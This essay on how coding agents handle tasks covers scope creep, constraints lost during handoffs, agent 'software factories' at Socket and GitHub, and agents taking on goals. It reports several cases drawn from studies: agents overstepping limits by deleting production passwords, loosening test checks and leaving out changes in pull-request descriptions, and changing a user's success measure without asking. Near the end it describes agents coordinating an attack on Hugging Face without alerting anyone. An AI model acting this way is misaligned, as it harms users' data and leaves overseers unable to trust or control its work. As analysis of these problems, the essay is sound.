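A better test is whether the work returns to a state it was in before. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave two agents a puzzle to solve together, with ten trials at each of eight sizes. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between positions without reaching a solution. A reviewer checking each move would have found nothing wrong, but could have seen the repetition by comparing positions. On the library's site, the same comparison would show that the event times were back in the format they had two tasks earlier.

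Some loops never revisit an old state. A reviewer can ask for a new label every time, and a backlog can grow through tasks that are all different. Programmers use a stricter test to prove that a loop in ordinary code will end. They look for a whole number that falls on every pass and can't go below zero. When the reviewer told worker B that the existing events were still wrong, the number of events with the wrong time could serve this purpose. If the correction reduced that number from 200 to zero, the extra round was useful.

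The number has to cover the whole request. In the time-zone loop, the count of wrong event times falls to zero whenever worker B finishes a repair, but the newsletter then prints the wrong hours. A count that includes both faults never reaches zero. For a standing objective such as "find bugs", a supervisor has no such number, because nobody knows how many bugs remain. The supervisor can only judge whether the latest finds were worth the effort of finding and fixing them.

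## Why do tasks grow beyond what was asked?

The backlog calculations assume that every task keeps the size it had when somebody filed it. Real tasks also grow, so a board can hold more and more work while the number of open tasks stays the same. Scope creep takes three forms:

| Form | On the library's board | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does more than its task says | Worker B adds time zones to the event times, then rewrites the dates in the room-booking pages | Compare the change with the task |
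| A task changes as agents rewrite it | Task 45 starts as "store time zones for events, leave the booking pages alone" and after three updates reads "fix date handling" | Compare the task with its earlier versions |
| A project widens through many reasonable tasks | The time-zone repair leads to a shared date library, then to new booking pages, then to new booking software | Trace each task back to the request |

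### Agents that do more than their task says

*Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to remove three lines of unused code from an open-source project and changed 16,881 lines in 89 files. The paper also covers 3,691 patches (sets of code changes) that agents wrote for 128 Java tasks. None of the tasks asked for refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does, but about 21% of the patches included it. Human developers had included it in 37% of theirs. The agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025.

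In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), Goel, Steenhoek and Hu tested newer models more directly. They took 7,660 runs in which an agent had solved its task and split each patch into blocks of changed lines. They then removed one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

| | Shorter tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | Longer tasks (DeepSWE) |
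|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code in an agent's patch, average | 11% | 20% |
| Unneeded code in a developer's patch, average | 14% | 22% |
| Share of agents' extra edits that are tests | 61% | 26% |
| Share of agents' extra edits that are code | 21% | 58% |

On the shorter tasks, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the original developer, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. The comparison with developers is less certain than it appears in the table, because tests don't cover everything a change is meant to do. When Goel and colleagues also compared how the program behaved with and without each block, the result reversed, and agents left more unneeded code than developers on the shorter tasks, by 4.5 percentage points.

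How much unneeded code an agent writes depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved about the same share of the shorter tasks, but Gemini left 3.6 times as many unneeded blocks of code per task. Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code as part of the fix itself, and very little was left over from debugging. In 89% of the cases checked, the unneeded code changed how the program behaved, for example by hiding an error, so a reviewer can't safely skip it.

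The agent's description of a pull request may not mention the extra work. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, classified 432 pull requests whose descriptions did not fully match the code and found that 22% of the descriptions left out significant changes. An automatic check found clear mismatches in 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests, but it caught only about half of the clear mismatches that people found in a sample.

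Extra actions are most serious when nobody can undo them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a directory that held junk, project files and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four products they tested deleted the passwords. They also compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of cases without that statement and never with it.

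The software around the model also mattered. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues, and as high as 27.7% in a more permissive product.

Cursor's workers left their tasks for a different reason. Lin reports that under a rule requiring every commit to be free of errors, a single typo could halt the whole system, and many workers tried to fix the same error and got in each other's way. This was a fairly sensible response to the rule, because no worker could finish its own task until the error was fixed, so fixing any error in the code became part of every worker's task.

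### The text of a task as an agent's instructions

An agent takes its instructions from the text of its task, so the way people write tasks affects how much the work grows. Armin Ronacher works on Pi, an open-source programming agent that its developers use to build Pi. In *Building Pi With Pi*, Ronacher (2026) explains that an issue used to be a message from a user to a maintainer, but is now also part of a prompt, because he hands the issue to an agent and asks it to reproduce the problem and propose a fix.

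The reporter's own agent rewrites many of these issues before they reach the project. A narrow observation, such as one command that crashes, then arrives with a confident guess about the cause, suggested repairs and a list of other errors that may be irrelevant. Ronacher finds that Pi treats the guesses as evidence and follows them. The team's standard prompt tells the agent not to trust any analysis in the issue and to work out its own from the code, but this only partly helps. He would rather receive only the command, the expected result, the actual result and the exact error. This is one maintainer's experience, and he gives no count of how often a wrong diagnosis misleads the agent.

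*What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) scores issues on 32 criteria, such as how well they define the problem and whether they give the agent a way to check its work, and statistically relates the scores to whether people accept the resulting change. Such an association doesn't prove that better wording leads to better work, since clearly written issues may also describe easier problems.

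Text that agents add during the work can widen a task too. In a case from *Adversarial Review*, the task was to add one option to the part of a program that writes tables. A single agent did it in 24 lines and passed the tests. In the version with a reviewer and a critic, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The critic didn't reject the question as out of scope, so the main agent treated it as a requirement. It added a new reading function and also removed an existing setting, and the 32-line result failed the tests.

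### What gets lost when agents rewrite a task

A task can also grow because a rewrite leaves out a restriction. If a rewrite of task 45 drops the words "leave the booking pages alone", the next worker has a larger job.

Such losses can happen easily on some boards. On the Agent Board, each update replaces the entire task, so an agent adding one line about its progress must also write back everything it means to keep. Hunt and colleagues chose this design because it forces an agent to state the task it believes it is changing. They acknowledge that an agent can erase a field by forgetting to include it.

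Agents sometimes edit the request itself. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested agents on writing functions whose descriptions were already in the code. OpenHands with GPT-5 changed the description in 59% of cases, while Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2%. The figures don't distinguish harmless rewording from a change of meaning.

The note experiment by Hunt and colleagues shows how an agent can leave out a fact it has. After 200 database tables, agents resuming from free-form notes almost always failed, while those resuming from notes written to a checklist never did. Agents that resumed from the full history succeeded in all 20 runs, so the history contained the information they needed. The agents writing free-form notes probably didn't know that their successors would need the number they usually left out. The checklist notes also cut the prompt for resuming from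 8,308 tokens to about 640, although writing the note cost more than this saved if the agent resumed only once.

That experiment involved a single handoff, and losses add up over several. If each rewrite keeps a constraint with probability *q*, independently of the other rewrites, the constraint survives *n* rewrites with probability

$$q^n$$

If a constraint has probability *q* = 0.9 of surviving each rewrite, it survives five rewrites 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If a task has four such constraints and the losses are independent, all four survive five rewrites 12% of the time.

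Real losses are less regular than this. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that summarize their history when it gets too long and then continue from the summary. One group of tasks came with three rules, including a ban on using the internet. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. If every summary had independently kept two thirds of the rules, fewer than 2% would have been left after ten. Some rules therefore seem to survive much better than others, although runs long enough to need ten summaries may also differ from shorter ones.

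Instructions that limit scope are especially likely to be lost when an agent's conversation is summarized. Salle and colleagues found that, in real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what not to change roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of its progress by rereading its files, but a limit on its work may exist only in the conversation.

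*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports heavier losses, mostly with smaller models. On average, summaries kept 17% of the constraints the researchers inserted into long histories. No summarization method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints that occurred naturally in GitHub issues. When a separate program extracted the inserted constraints and attached them to the summary, over 90% survived.

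A constraint can also stay in the text but be weakened to a suggestion. Suppose task 45 says "Do not change stored event times until the librarian agrees". An agent handing off the task might shorten this to "the librarian may want to review this", and the next worker could then start without the librarian's agreement. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such handoffs in simulated office tasks where an agent lacked a required approval. Repeated compression weakened or removed the requirement in 97.2% of cases, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 31.9%. In a separate test with damaged handoffs, restoring the full requirement reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. The researchers deliberately created conditions that could weaken a requirement, so these figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

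Writing each update from the original record can prevent much of the loss. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had chains of eight agents play small games with hidden rules. Each agent played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. After eight games, a chain had learned about as much as a single agent with a full memory learned in four. When the writer of each note could also read the record of every earlier game, the chain recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest, without making the notes longer.

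Asking the writers to keep a structured ledger made little difference in Liu's games, even though a checklist worked perfectly in the note experiment. This is probably because the agent with the checklist already had the facts and only had to copy them, while the agents in the games had to discover rules that might not show up in a single game. As with the checklist, an agent can copy the constraints in the librarian's request, so a board that keeps her original wording should prevent most losses of this kind.

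### How reasonable tasks widen a project

Cursor's browser project grew in scope because its vague instructions didn't specify which features mattered most. Agents assigned "spec implementation", meaning support for the official web standards, worked extensively on obscure features that few websites use. Each of those features is in the standards, so a supervisor who checked the tasks one by one would have had little reason to object.

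Explicit limits helped. Cursor asked agents to build a browser from scratch, but they still used outside libraries for parts they could have written. For a later run, Cursor named the libraries they must not use, which corrected the problem. Lin concludes that constraints work better than instructions, and reports that "No TODOs, no partial implementations" was more effective than a reminder to finish the work. Cursor was changing many things at once, so the paired prompts of Qu and colleagues are stronger evidence that stating a limit makes a difference.

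A project can also grow when agents judge each new task only against the one that prompted it. Suppose that 90% of follow-up tasks are necessary for the task before them. Five steps from the original request, about 41% of tasks (1 − 0.9⁵) would depend on at least one unnecessary step, even if each task looked reasonable to the agent that filed it. Measurements of unneeded code would not detect this, because every patch could match its own task.

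### When tasks are too narrow

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) recommends giving agents narrowly scoped work, because people merge larger changes less often. Smaller tasks should also help keep agents within what was asked, unless a task is too narrow to cover the whole problem.

Suppose the library's planner files a separate task for every event with a wrong time. One worker moves the June reading by an hour, another does the same for a talk in July, and visitors arrive on time for both. No worker has seen enough of the site to realize that it doesn't store time zones, so the next event's time will be wrong too.

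The chains in Liu's experiment failed in a similar way, because an agent couldn't work out some of the rules from one game. The games were artificial, but a programmer who sees one symptom of a fault faces much the same difficulty.

Ronacher describes a case in Pi's code. An agent told that a damaged session log crashes the program that reads it will often make the reader accept damaged logs. It may then add a fallback, a conversion for old logs, more debugging output and tests for all of it. Ronacher thinks the right repair is almost always to prevent the program from writing damaged logs. The task mentions only the reader, so the agent looks for a solution there. A task that is too narrow can therefore produce more code than a broader one.

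Lin saw a related effect when agents were given lists of specific things to do: they concentrated on those items and gave less attention to everything else, including the purpose of the work. A useful task therefore needs to state both the result the requester wants and the limits on the work. With "Visitors' calendars must show the correct local time for every event, without changes to the booking pages", a worker is free to find the missing time zones and still knows where to stop.

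### Telling useful discovery from scope creep

Some work that nobody asked for is valuable, as the time-zone repair was. The tests that agents added in the study by Goel and colleagues were also useful. The researchers planted small faults in the finished code, and the added tests caught 68% of them, while the projects' existing tests in the same files caught 46%. The added tests also caught 23% of the faults that the benchmark's own tests missed. An agent that did only what it was asked would have left out most of these tests.

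The method that Goel and colleagues used on blocks of code also works for tasks, where the question is whether the original request would still be met if nobody did the task. The test has to use the request as the person made it, since a later version of the task may already include the extra work.

| Work | If nobody does it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Store time zones for events | The button gives some visitors the wrong hour | Part of the request |
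| Correct last year's events | The button works for every coming event | Ask whether the request covers past events |
| Add tests for the calendar file | The button works, but a later fault may go unnoticed | Not strictly needed, but usually welcome |
| Rewrite the dates in the booking pages | The button works | Outside the request |

Judging whether a block of code is needed requires an accurate description of what the requester wanted. When judged by the benchmark's tests alone, a third of the blocks that human developers had written looked unneeded. With additional checks on behavior, that fell to 3%. Removing one piece at a time to see whether it is needed can also mislead, because two safeguards against the same fault will each seem unnecessary while the other is in place.

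Agents can apply the test themselves, but not very reliably. When Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every part of their own patches and drop the rest, about two thirds of the code the models dropped was unneeded, but this was only about a third of all the unneeded code. Automatic removal, using the agent's own tests and the project's existing ones, found two thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removed was needed, and 11% of the patches no longer solved their task.

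Work that fails the test may still be worth doing. If worker B notices a security hole in the booking pages while repairing the time zones, somebody should fix it, even though the calendar button works without that fix. Worker B can describe the hole in a separate task instead of fixing it, so the librarian can decide whether to widen the project before anyone does the work.

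## What happens when agents file most of the issues?

When agents file only a few extra tasks a week, the librarian can decide about each one herself. At Socket, a security software company, agents working on one product filed about 45 issues a day.

In October 2026, Jiang and Lysenko published a study of two groups of agents at Socket, their employer. They call each group a software factory, meaning a set of specialized roles and repeatable steps that handles the many fixes, tests and releases a product needs after its first prototype.

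### Two factories at Socket

One factory maintains a command-line tool that applies security patches to the outside packages other software depends on. About 30 agents start on fixed schedules and coordinate only through GitHub, which holds the project's code, issues and pull requests. No agent or program directs the others.

Each agent has a standing objective, such as "find bugs" or "improve the automated checks". On every run, it reads the board, does one limited piece of work toward that objective, and exits. Unlike a task, a standing objective has no end. Worker B's job was over once the site stored time zones, but an agent told to find bugs looks again at its next scheduled run, whether or not anyone wants another report.

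The other factory maintains a test harness, software that checks a security patch by attacking the patched package and then running ordinary tests. The harness returned no verdict in 28% of reruns, and the agents had to find out why. They share a work list in a database. A scout sorts the failures into types of defect, a fixer proposes repairs, a verifier reruns the checks, a judge rejects any repair that would help only one package, and a recovery agent restarts blocked runs. Their tasks begin with failures that have already happened, so these agents don't search for work as a bug hunter does.

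| | Command-line tool | Test harness |
|---|---|---|
| Shared board | GitHub | Work list in a database |
| Period of study | 15 days | 17 days |
| Work found | 704 new issues | 134 types of defect |
| Fixed | 450 (64%) | 21 (16%) |
| Cost of the agents | $17 per merged change, on one sampled day | $41 per merged fix |
| Known wrong fixes | At least 25 of 450 | 3 of 14 that the researchers replayed |

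The two factories did different work, so the table can't show which design is better. People also amended 7 of the 21 harness fixes, and the operators stopped those agents on day 16.

### A backlog that leveled off

The command-line project merged 2.2 pull requests per day before the agents started and about 35 per day afterwards, with a peak of 115 on day 9. Agents filed 95% of the 704 new issues. Merged pull requests closed 450 of the new issues as fixed, and half of those were closed within 46 hours. Open issues peaked at 323 and settled at about 140 once new reports arrived about as fast as fixes.

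More than 100 new issues also appear to have been closed without a fix. Agents and people together fixed 450 of the 704, leaving 254, but only about 140 issues were still open. The rest may have been duplicates or false alarms.

The board's apparent balance may have come from limits imposed from outside it. Socket added the agents gradually, up to day 11, so the full group ran for only about four of the 15 days. The agents ran on fixed schedules, so a longer list couldn't start more of them. Limited capacity for running automated checks held them back further, and the maintainer changed their instructions 16 times. A system that starts new agents whenever work piles up would lack the most important of these limits, the fixed schedules.

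If the bug hunters had also run short of easily found bugs, the next large feature would introduce more, and the backlog could rise again.

The 95% figure is consistent with two very different explanations for the agents' issues. People filed about 35 issues, or a little over two a day. If finished tasks had produced all the rest, each task would have created about 0.95 new issues on average, close to the point at which a backlog grows without limit. If scheduled bug hunters had produced all the rest, finished tasks would have created none, and the maintainer could shrink the backlog by running fewer bug hunters. The same leveling off could occur in either case, so only a record of what prompted each issue could distinguish the two.

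### Checks that agents helped to write

At Socket, pull requests went through automated checks, and a second person approved 534 of the 541 that the project merged. Agents wrote 40 of the 58 pull requests that changed the configuration of those checks, the files that control which tests run and when.

Two language models rated the effects of the agents' changes and classified 7 of the 40 as loosening the checks. In one kind of change, agents moved the end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole program, from every pull request to a nightly run. Pull requests then got through faster, but a change that broke the program could reach the shared code hours before the relevant test ran. This is a reasonable way to meet the objective "make the checks faster", and an agent with only that objective has little reason to consider how the delay affects everyone else.

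People reviewed these changes, and only the maintainer changed the agents' instructions. But one reviewer approved 502 pull requests, an average of 33 a day, without requesting any revisions. That record doesn't show whether the reviewer checked carefully and found nothing wrong or barely looked. Jiang and Lysenko cite the figure as a reason to doubt that the review was effective, and the wrong fixes support their doubt. On day 7, Socket added an automatic merge queue, which rejected 29 failing pull requests from agents.

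By day 17, Jiang and Lysenko had identified 25 wrong fixes, or 5.6% of the 450. Of the 25, 17 broke another case of the same problem and 8 left part of the problem unrepaired, as worker B's first time-zone repair did when it skipped the existing events. Nobody reopened any of the 25 issues, so a supervisor who judged quality by the number of reopened issues, a common sign of faulty repairs, would have counted no errors.

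Bug-hunting agents filed most of the reports that exposed these errors, and 22 of the 25 errors were found within a day of the merge. This is a reason to have such agents, but it also means that the known error rate depends on how thoroughly they search, so 5.6% is a minimum. If an agent reports a wrong fix as a new issue, the second repair can count as another fixed issue, so a failed fix can raise the project's total.

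### Product, backlog and evaluator

Researchers usually measure coding agents on a fixed list of tasks with fixed tests. Jiang and Lysenko argue that this doesn't describe a software factory, because its agents change the tasks and the tests as well as the product. They write the state of the factory at time *t* as

$$S_t = (P_t, B_t, E_t)$$

where *P* is the product, *B* is the backlog and *E* is the evaluator, meaning all the tests and reviews that judge the work. Measured progress is the evaluator's verdict on the other two:

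$$\hat{R}_t = E_t(P_t, B_t)$$

An agent can raise this number by improving the product, but there are three other ways. It can file issues that are easy to fix, which changes *B*. It can alter the tests, so that the next evaluator depends on the agent's own action *a*:

$$E_{t+1} = G(E_t, a_t)$$

Here *G* is the process by which the factory's checks change. Finally, an agent can merge work before anyone has had time to discover that it is wrong.

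On the library's board, an agent could file ten issues about uneven spacing on the event page, fix all ten and move a slow test to the nightly run. The board would show ten more completed tasks and every check would pass sooner, but the calendar button would be no closer to done. This could happen without any agent intending it. Jiang and Lysenko found no evidence that Socket's agents deliberately exploited their measures, and they didn't test whether the looser checks had let any wrong fixes through.

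To show how much the choice of measure matters, they recalculate the factory's output. It fixed 450 issues, but a fix is no use to customers until a release includes it. Two releases delivered 425. Half of the fixes took more than 3.9 days to get from the merge into a release, and this delay had one benefit, because it left time to correct 14 of the wrong fixes before customers received them. Another 7 went out uncorrected, which leaves

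$$425 - 7 = 418$$

fixes that reached users with no detected error. The true number of correct fixes can only be lower, since some errors may still be undiscovered.

Going from 450 to 418 is a modest reduction. It is harder to tell how much the 418 fixes were worth. If agents filed the same share of these issues as of all issues, only about 21 of the fixes addressed something a person had reported. The others may matter just as much, because a bug that breaks installation is worth fixing whoever finds it, but in the total it counts the same as a clumsy error message. Jiang and Lysenko propose that the maintainer assign each issue a severity from a list drawn up in advance, and that changes to the checks never count as progress on the product. They also want to judge the work with tests that agents cannot edit.

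The study covers two factories at one company for little more than two weeks, with no control group. Merges rose while Socket was adding agents and the maintainer was changing their instructions, so the study can't show how much of the rise the arrangement itself caused. Jiang and Lysenko have written a 1,400-word prompt intended to set up such a factory in one session, but haven't yet evaluated it. They plan five months of experiments. Detecting whether better tests halve the rate of wrong fixes would alone require more than 800 fixes in each group, or about three months of work at the factory's recent pace.

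### Who creates the tasks in other projects

GitHub Agentic Workflows lets developers write an agent's instructions in a text file, along with the schedule or event that starts the agent. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 25,014 of these workflows in 5,051 projects. Of the 6,040 with usable logs, 79% had run on a schedule, so agents that start work without a request are no longer unusual.

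Many of them also create work for others. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues read the instructions in 288 such files for *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026). About 42% told the agent to publish its result as a new issue or discussion, while 38% set some limit on resources, such as time, retries or the number of issues. The second figure excludes limits set in the configuration at the top of the file, so the true share may be higher.

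GitHub tested the idea on a much larger scale than Socket did. According to GitHub's *Welcome to Peli's Agent Factory* (2026), its developers ran more than 100 workflows, mostly on a single project, and admit that "no one can read all these outputs". Some tasks begin when a developer writes "/plan" under an issue, and an agent called Plan Command splits it into smaller issues. Another agent, Discussion Task Miner, continuously searches the project's discussions for tasks without being asked.

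A third agent, Issue Arborist, groups related issues. According to GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026), it created 18 parent issues and published 77 reports as discussions. Discussion Task Miner searches discussions for work, so it could turn one agent's report into another agent's task without a person having asked for either.

KubeStellar Console, a dashboard for managing groups of servers, has one main maintainer, Andy Anderson of IBM Research. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the project had 5,282 new issues in 100 days. An automated quality checker created 654 of them, or 12%. Other programs filed issues about unreliable tests and errors in production, so people must have filed less than 88%, but users' requests and bug reports still drove much of the work.

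People had the smallest part in TheBotCompany, a research system (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). The user answered two questions, what to build and how to tell whether it succeeded, in 20 to 80 words. One manager agent then set milestones, a second hired worker agents and gave them tasks, and a third decided whether each milestone was complete. The agents used a private issue tracker so that failed attempts wouldn't clutter a public one. People could file issues too, but the researchers filed none during the four long projects, so agents created every task.

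### What the projects measured

| Project | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub, Plan Command | Pull requests merged | 514 of 761 |
| GitHub, Discussion Task Miner | Pull requests merged | 60 of 105 |
| KubeStellar Console | Pull requests merged, out of those merged or closed | 4,499 of 5,212 |
| TheBotCompany | Milestones completed in four projects | 164 in 142 hours |

The GitHub figures come from the last post in GitHub's *Meet the Workflows*. Projects merged a larger share of the work when a developer had asked for the plan, but the two agents handle different kinds of tasks, so the request may not explain the gap. GitHub's count usefully credits a pull request to the agent that created the original issue, and the post traces examples from a discussion to an issue to a merged change. A supervisor at GitHub can therefore find out where such a change came from.

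Still, a merge rate measures only how often someone accepted a change. At Socket, all 25 wrong fixes came from merged work. The rate also doesn't show whether the tasks were worth doing, since a project can merge every change made for trivial tasks.

Anderson reports that KubeStellar closed 150 issues a day in April 2026, up from 32 in March, and credits Hive, a new system that coordinates several agents. But Hive had been running for only about a week, and Anderson attributes just over 36 closed issues to it. At 150 a day, a week's total would be about 1,050, so most of the increase must have had some other cause.

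In TheBotCompany, agents changed the evaluator more fundamentally than at Socket. One user asked for a program that converts LaTeX, a typesetting language, into PDFs identical to those an existing program produces. The planning agent concluded that exact identity was impossible and decided to measure the pixel-by-pixel similarity of the pages instead. The verifying agent used this measure for the rest of the project, and 18 of its 97 verdicts were rejections. After 95 milestones, the planner declared the project complete at an average similarity of 99.21%.

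Lyu and colleagues count this project as one of four successes, though it failed by the standard the user had set. The new measure was sensible, and the user might well have agreed to it, but nobody asked them. In two of the other projects, exact external tests determined whether the work was correct, and the verifying agent rejected nothing.

A separate experiment gives better evidence of quality, because outsiders wrote the tests. Lyu and colleagues report that TheBotCompany averaged 53.2 points out of 80 on five hard programming problems, while a single agent running the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged 43.6. But TheBotCompany used 65% more tokens per attempt, and on one problem it spent about 120 cycles on a bug it never fixed.

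### What people still decided

At GitHub, developers chose which issues to plan, and the company says maintainers keep control by reviewing pull requests. In .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, people also decide on changes to the agents' instructions. One agent investigates failed tests every 12 hours and files issues, and another tries to fix them. Once a day, a third reads their work and the maintainers' reactions, and proposes new instructions for both. After maintainers rejected an attempt to change a cryptography test, this agent proposed a rule that such cases should go to specialists, and the project adopted it after a review. At Socket, the maintainer personally wrote every change to the instructions, which takes more effort but keeps agents from drafting their own rules.

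Anderson's decisions at KubeStellar also determined which issues the quality checker would create next. The software recorded how often he merged its proposals in each category. He merged 62% of its accessibility proposals, so it focused more on that category. In the "operator" category, he merged 11 pull requests and closed 129, so the software stopped creating issues of that kind.

Socket's command-line factory had no comparable limit on what agents filed, and copying KubeStellar's might not have helped, because that method depends on a person rejecting unwanted work. A reviewer who approves 502 pull requests without an objection gives the software no rejections to act on. The method can also shut a category down for good, because a category with no new proposals can't improve its record unless someone resets it.

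Hive further weakens the link to Anderson's preferences because, except in areas marked as high-risk, it merges changes once they pass the checks, without waiting for him. The acceptance rate then mostly reflects whether the work passed its tests, and a useless change can pass as easily as a useful one. In an article for the CNCF, the foundation that hosts KubeStellar, Anderson writes that it remains his job to decide "what's worth building" and what to refuse. Under Hive, he would have to do this mainly by setting policy in advance and checking merged changes afterwards.

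The web framework Astro leaves more of these decisions to its users. Phillips, in *How we built a software factory to drive Astro’s GitHub issue count*, describes agents that reproduce a reported bug, look for its cause and prepare a trial version with a fix. The person who reported the bug tries that version, and the software opens a pull request only if they confirm that it works. Astro's open issues fell from more than 200 to about 30. This fall is easier to interpret than Socket's because the agents were working through users' reports and someone with the original problem had tested the fix.

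## Can agents take on goals that no person assigned?

At Socket, agents chose which bugs to report, but a person had told them to look for bugs. Agents elsewhere have adopted goals that no person chose, usually by extending an assigned goal or accepting one from another agent. There is much less evidence that agents form goals unconnected to anything people gave them.

### Where a goal can come from

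A person can be behind an agent's goal more or less directly:

| Origin of the goal | Example on the library's board | Self-assigned? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtask of a request | Worker A generates the calendar file so that the button will work | No |
| Standing objective | The librarian has asked agents to "raise attendance", and one files a task for reminder emails | No, even if she dislikes the emails |
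| Another agent's post | A worker finds a note asking all agents to help list frequent visitors, and starts collecting names | Only if no person's aim lies behind the note |
| Choice to go against instructions | Worker B rewrites the booking pages after the librarian said to leave them alone | Only if the rewrite doesn't serve her request |

Disobeying an instruction is different from having a goal of one's own. Worker B may rewrite the booking pages because it sees no other way to make the button work. In that case it disobeys the librarian to do what she asked. An agent that wrote poems in the comments on task 44 might break no instruction, but it would have a goal that no person assigned.

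People can disagree about such cases because it isn't clear how far a person's aim extends. Reminder emails are outside the librarian's aim if she wanted only a button, but within it if she wanted to serve the library's visitors. That broader aim would also cover almost anything else an agent might do for a library. A very strict reading is too narrow, because it would count even task 45 as self-assigned when she never mentioned time zones.

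Training makes it harder to tell whether a person assigned a goal. If a developer trains a model to cooperate and an agent using that model then helps another agent unprompted, one could argue either that nobody assigned the help or that the developer assigned it in advance. On public trackers, the person who writes a post may also have no authority over the agents that read it. An agent that acts on such a post has a goal that a person set, but its operator might object to that goal as strongly as to one that nobody set.

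A practical test is whether the agent would drop an aim that no longer served the request. If worker B is rewriting the booking pages only to get the button working, it should stop when the button works.

### Using another agent's work without meaning to cooperate

A shared-store experiment at Tampere University shows how easily an observer can mistake ordinary note-taking for teamwork. In one run, Abrahamsson and colleagues asked one agent for the sum of the digits of 861298, which is 34, and another for the sum of the digits of 659838, which is 39. Both agents had to submit the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number or knew that another agent existed. Each checked the store, found it empty and saved its own sum under the name used in its task. Each then checked again, found the other's sum and submitted the correct product.

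With GPT-6 Astra, nearly every pair succeeded through the shared store, and none did with private stores. A second researcher from the same group repeated the experiment and found the same pattern.

But the agents were probably not writing for each other, because the prompts were the same in both conditions and no agent could tell whether others could read its entries. The table shows the number of runs, out of 50, in which at least one of the two agents saved a result. The original experiment is listed first and the replication second.

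| Instruction to check the workspace again | Shared store | Private store |
|---|---|---|
| Included | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Removed | 28 and 23 | 27 and 20 |

Agents saved their results about as often when nobody else could read them, as one would expect if they were keeping notes for themselves.

When the agents weren't instructed to check the store again, they looked only once, while it was still empty, so they almost never read each other's entries. An agent that had the goal of finding a partner would have had a reason to look again without a reminder.

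The readers' recorded reasoning supports the same conclusion. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the reasoning of 381 agents that had read another agent's entry, and only 21 mentioned another worker or agent. None of the 100 agents running on GPT-6 Astra did. Recorded reasoning can leave things out, but a simple explanation for the behavior is that the task named a missing value and the store had an entry with that name.

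Other models produced different results, also for ordinary reasons. Claude Sonnet 5 agents seldom saved their halves, and pairs of them almost never succeeded. When the researchers put both halves in the store beforehand, the pairs succeeded in 48 of 50 runs, and in all 50 in the replication, so the agents readily used results they had not produced. But filling the store beforehand also meant that the agents didn't have to check it a second time, so the failure to save results may not explain the whole difference.

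Abrahamsson and colleagues distinguish between reading another agent's entry, being influenced by it and intending to cooperate. The experiment establishes the first two but not the third. To test for intention, researchers would have to vary what agents know about who can read their entries and see whether the agents write differently.

The rate of joint success also depends on the setup. In an earlier replication that used the second researcher's own wording, pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents succeeded in only 13 of 50 runs, though they also ran at a lower reasoning-effort setting.

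### Agents that organized their own work

Agents deliberately wrote to each other before and during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the events on behalf of METR and the AI safety organization Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13.

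No person managed this work. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues describe the newcomer as its designated successor, so it was self-appointed only in the sense that no person chose it. The newcomer wrote in its reasoning that there were "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the newcomer. Smith's Contract Net also let contractors subcontract, but each manager could end the work beneath it.

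The agents also developed shared rules. They named an "owner" for a piece of work and used words such as "HOLD", "STOP" and "VETO" to keep others from interfering. When the owner of one shared file went silent, a teammate announced a countdown and took over after nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. This resembles a lease that expires when its holder crashes, except that the agents relied on custom instead of software. Custom sometimes failed, as when one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, received no answer and went ahead.

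Some agents risked their own tasks to help the group. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to try experiments that could benefit others. Some of these agents crashed or ended their own runs as a result.

A few agents held back. One recognized the attack as malicious and did not take part. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when a third agent vetoed it as improper. Both of these agents treated the board as an authority that could approve agents' actions. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person to the misconduct, and none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed passwords wasn't its task, although many agents helped each other with work outside their own tasks.

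### Why the agents joined in

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. They included these programs unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is usable. Agents that concluded their task was impossible often looked for another way to get a passing score.

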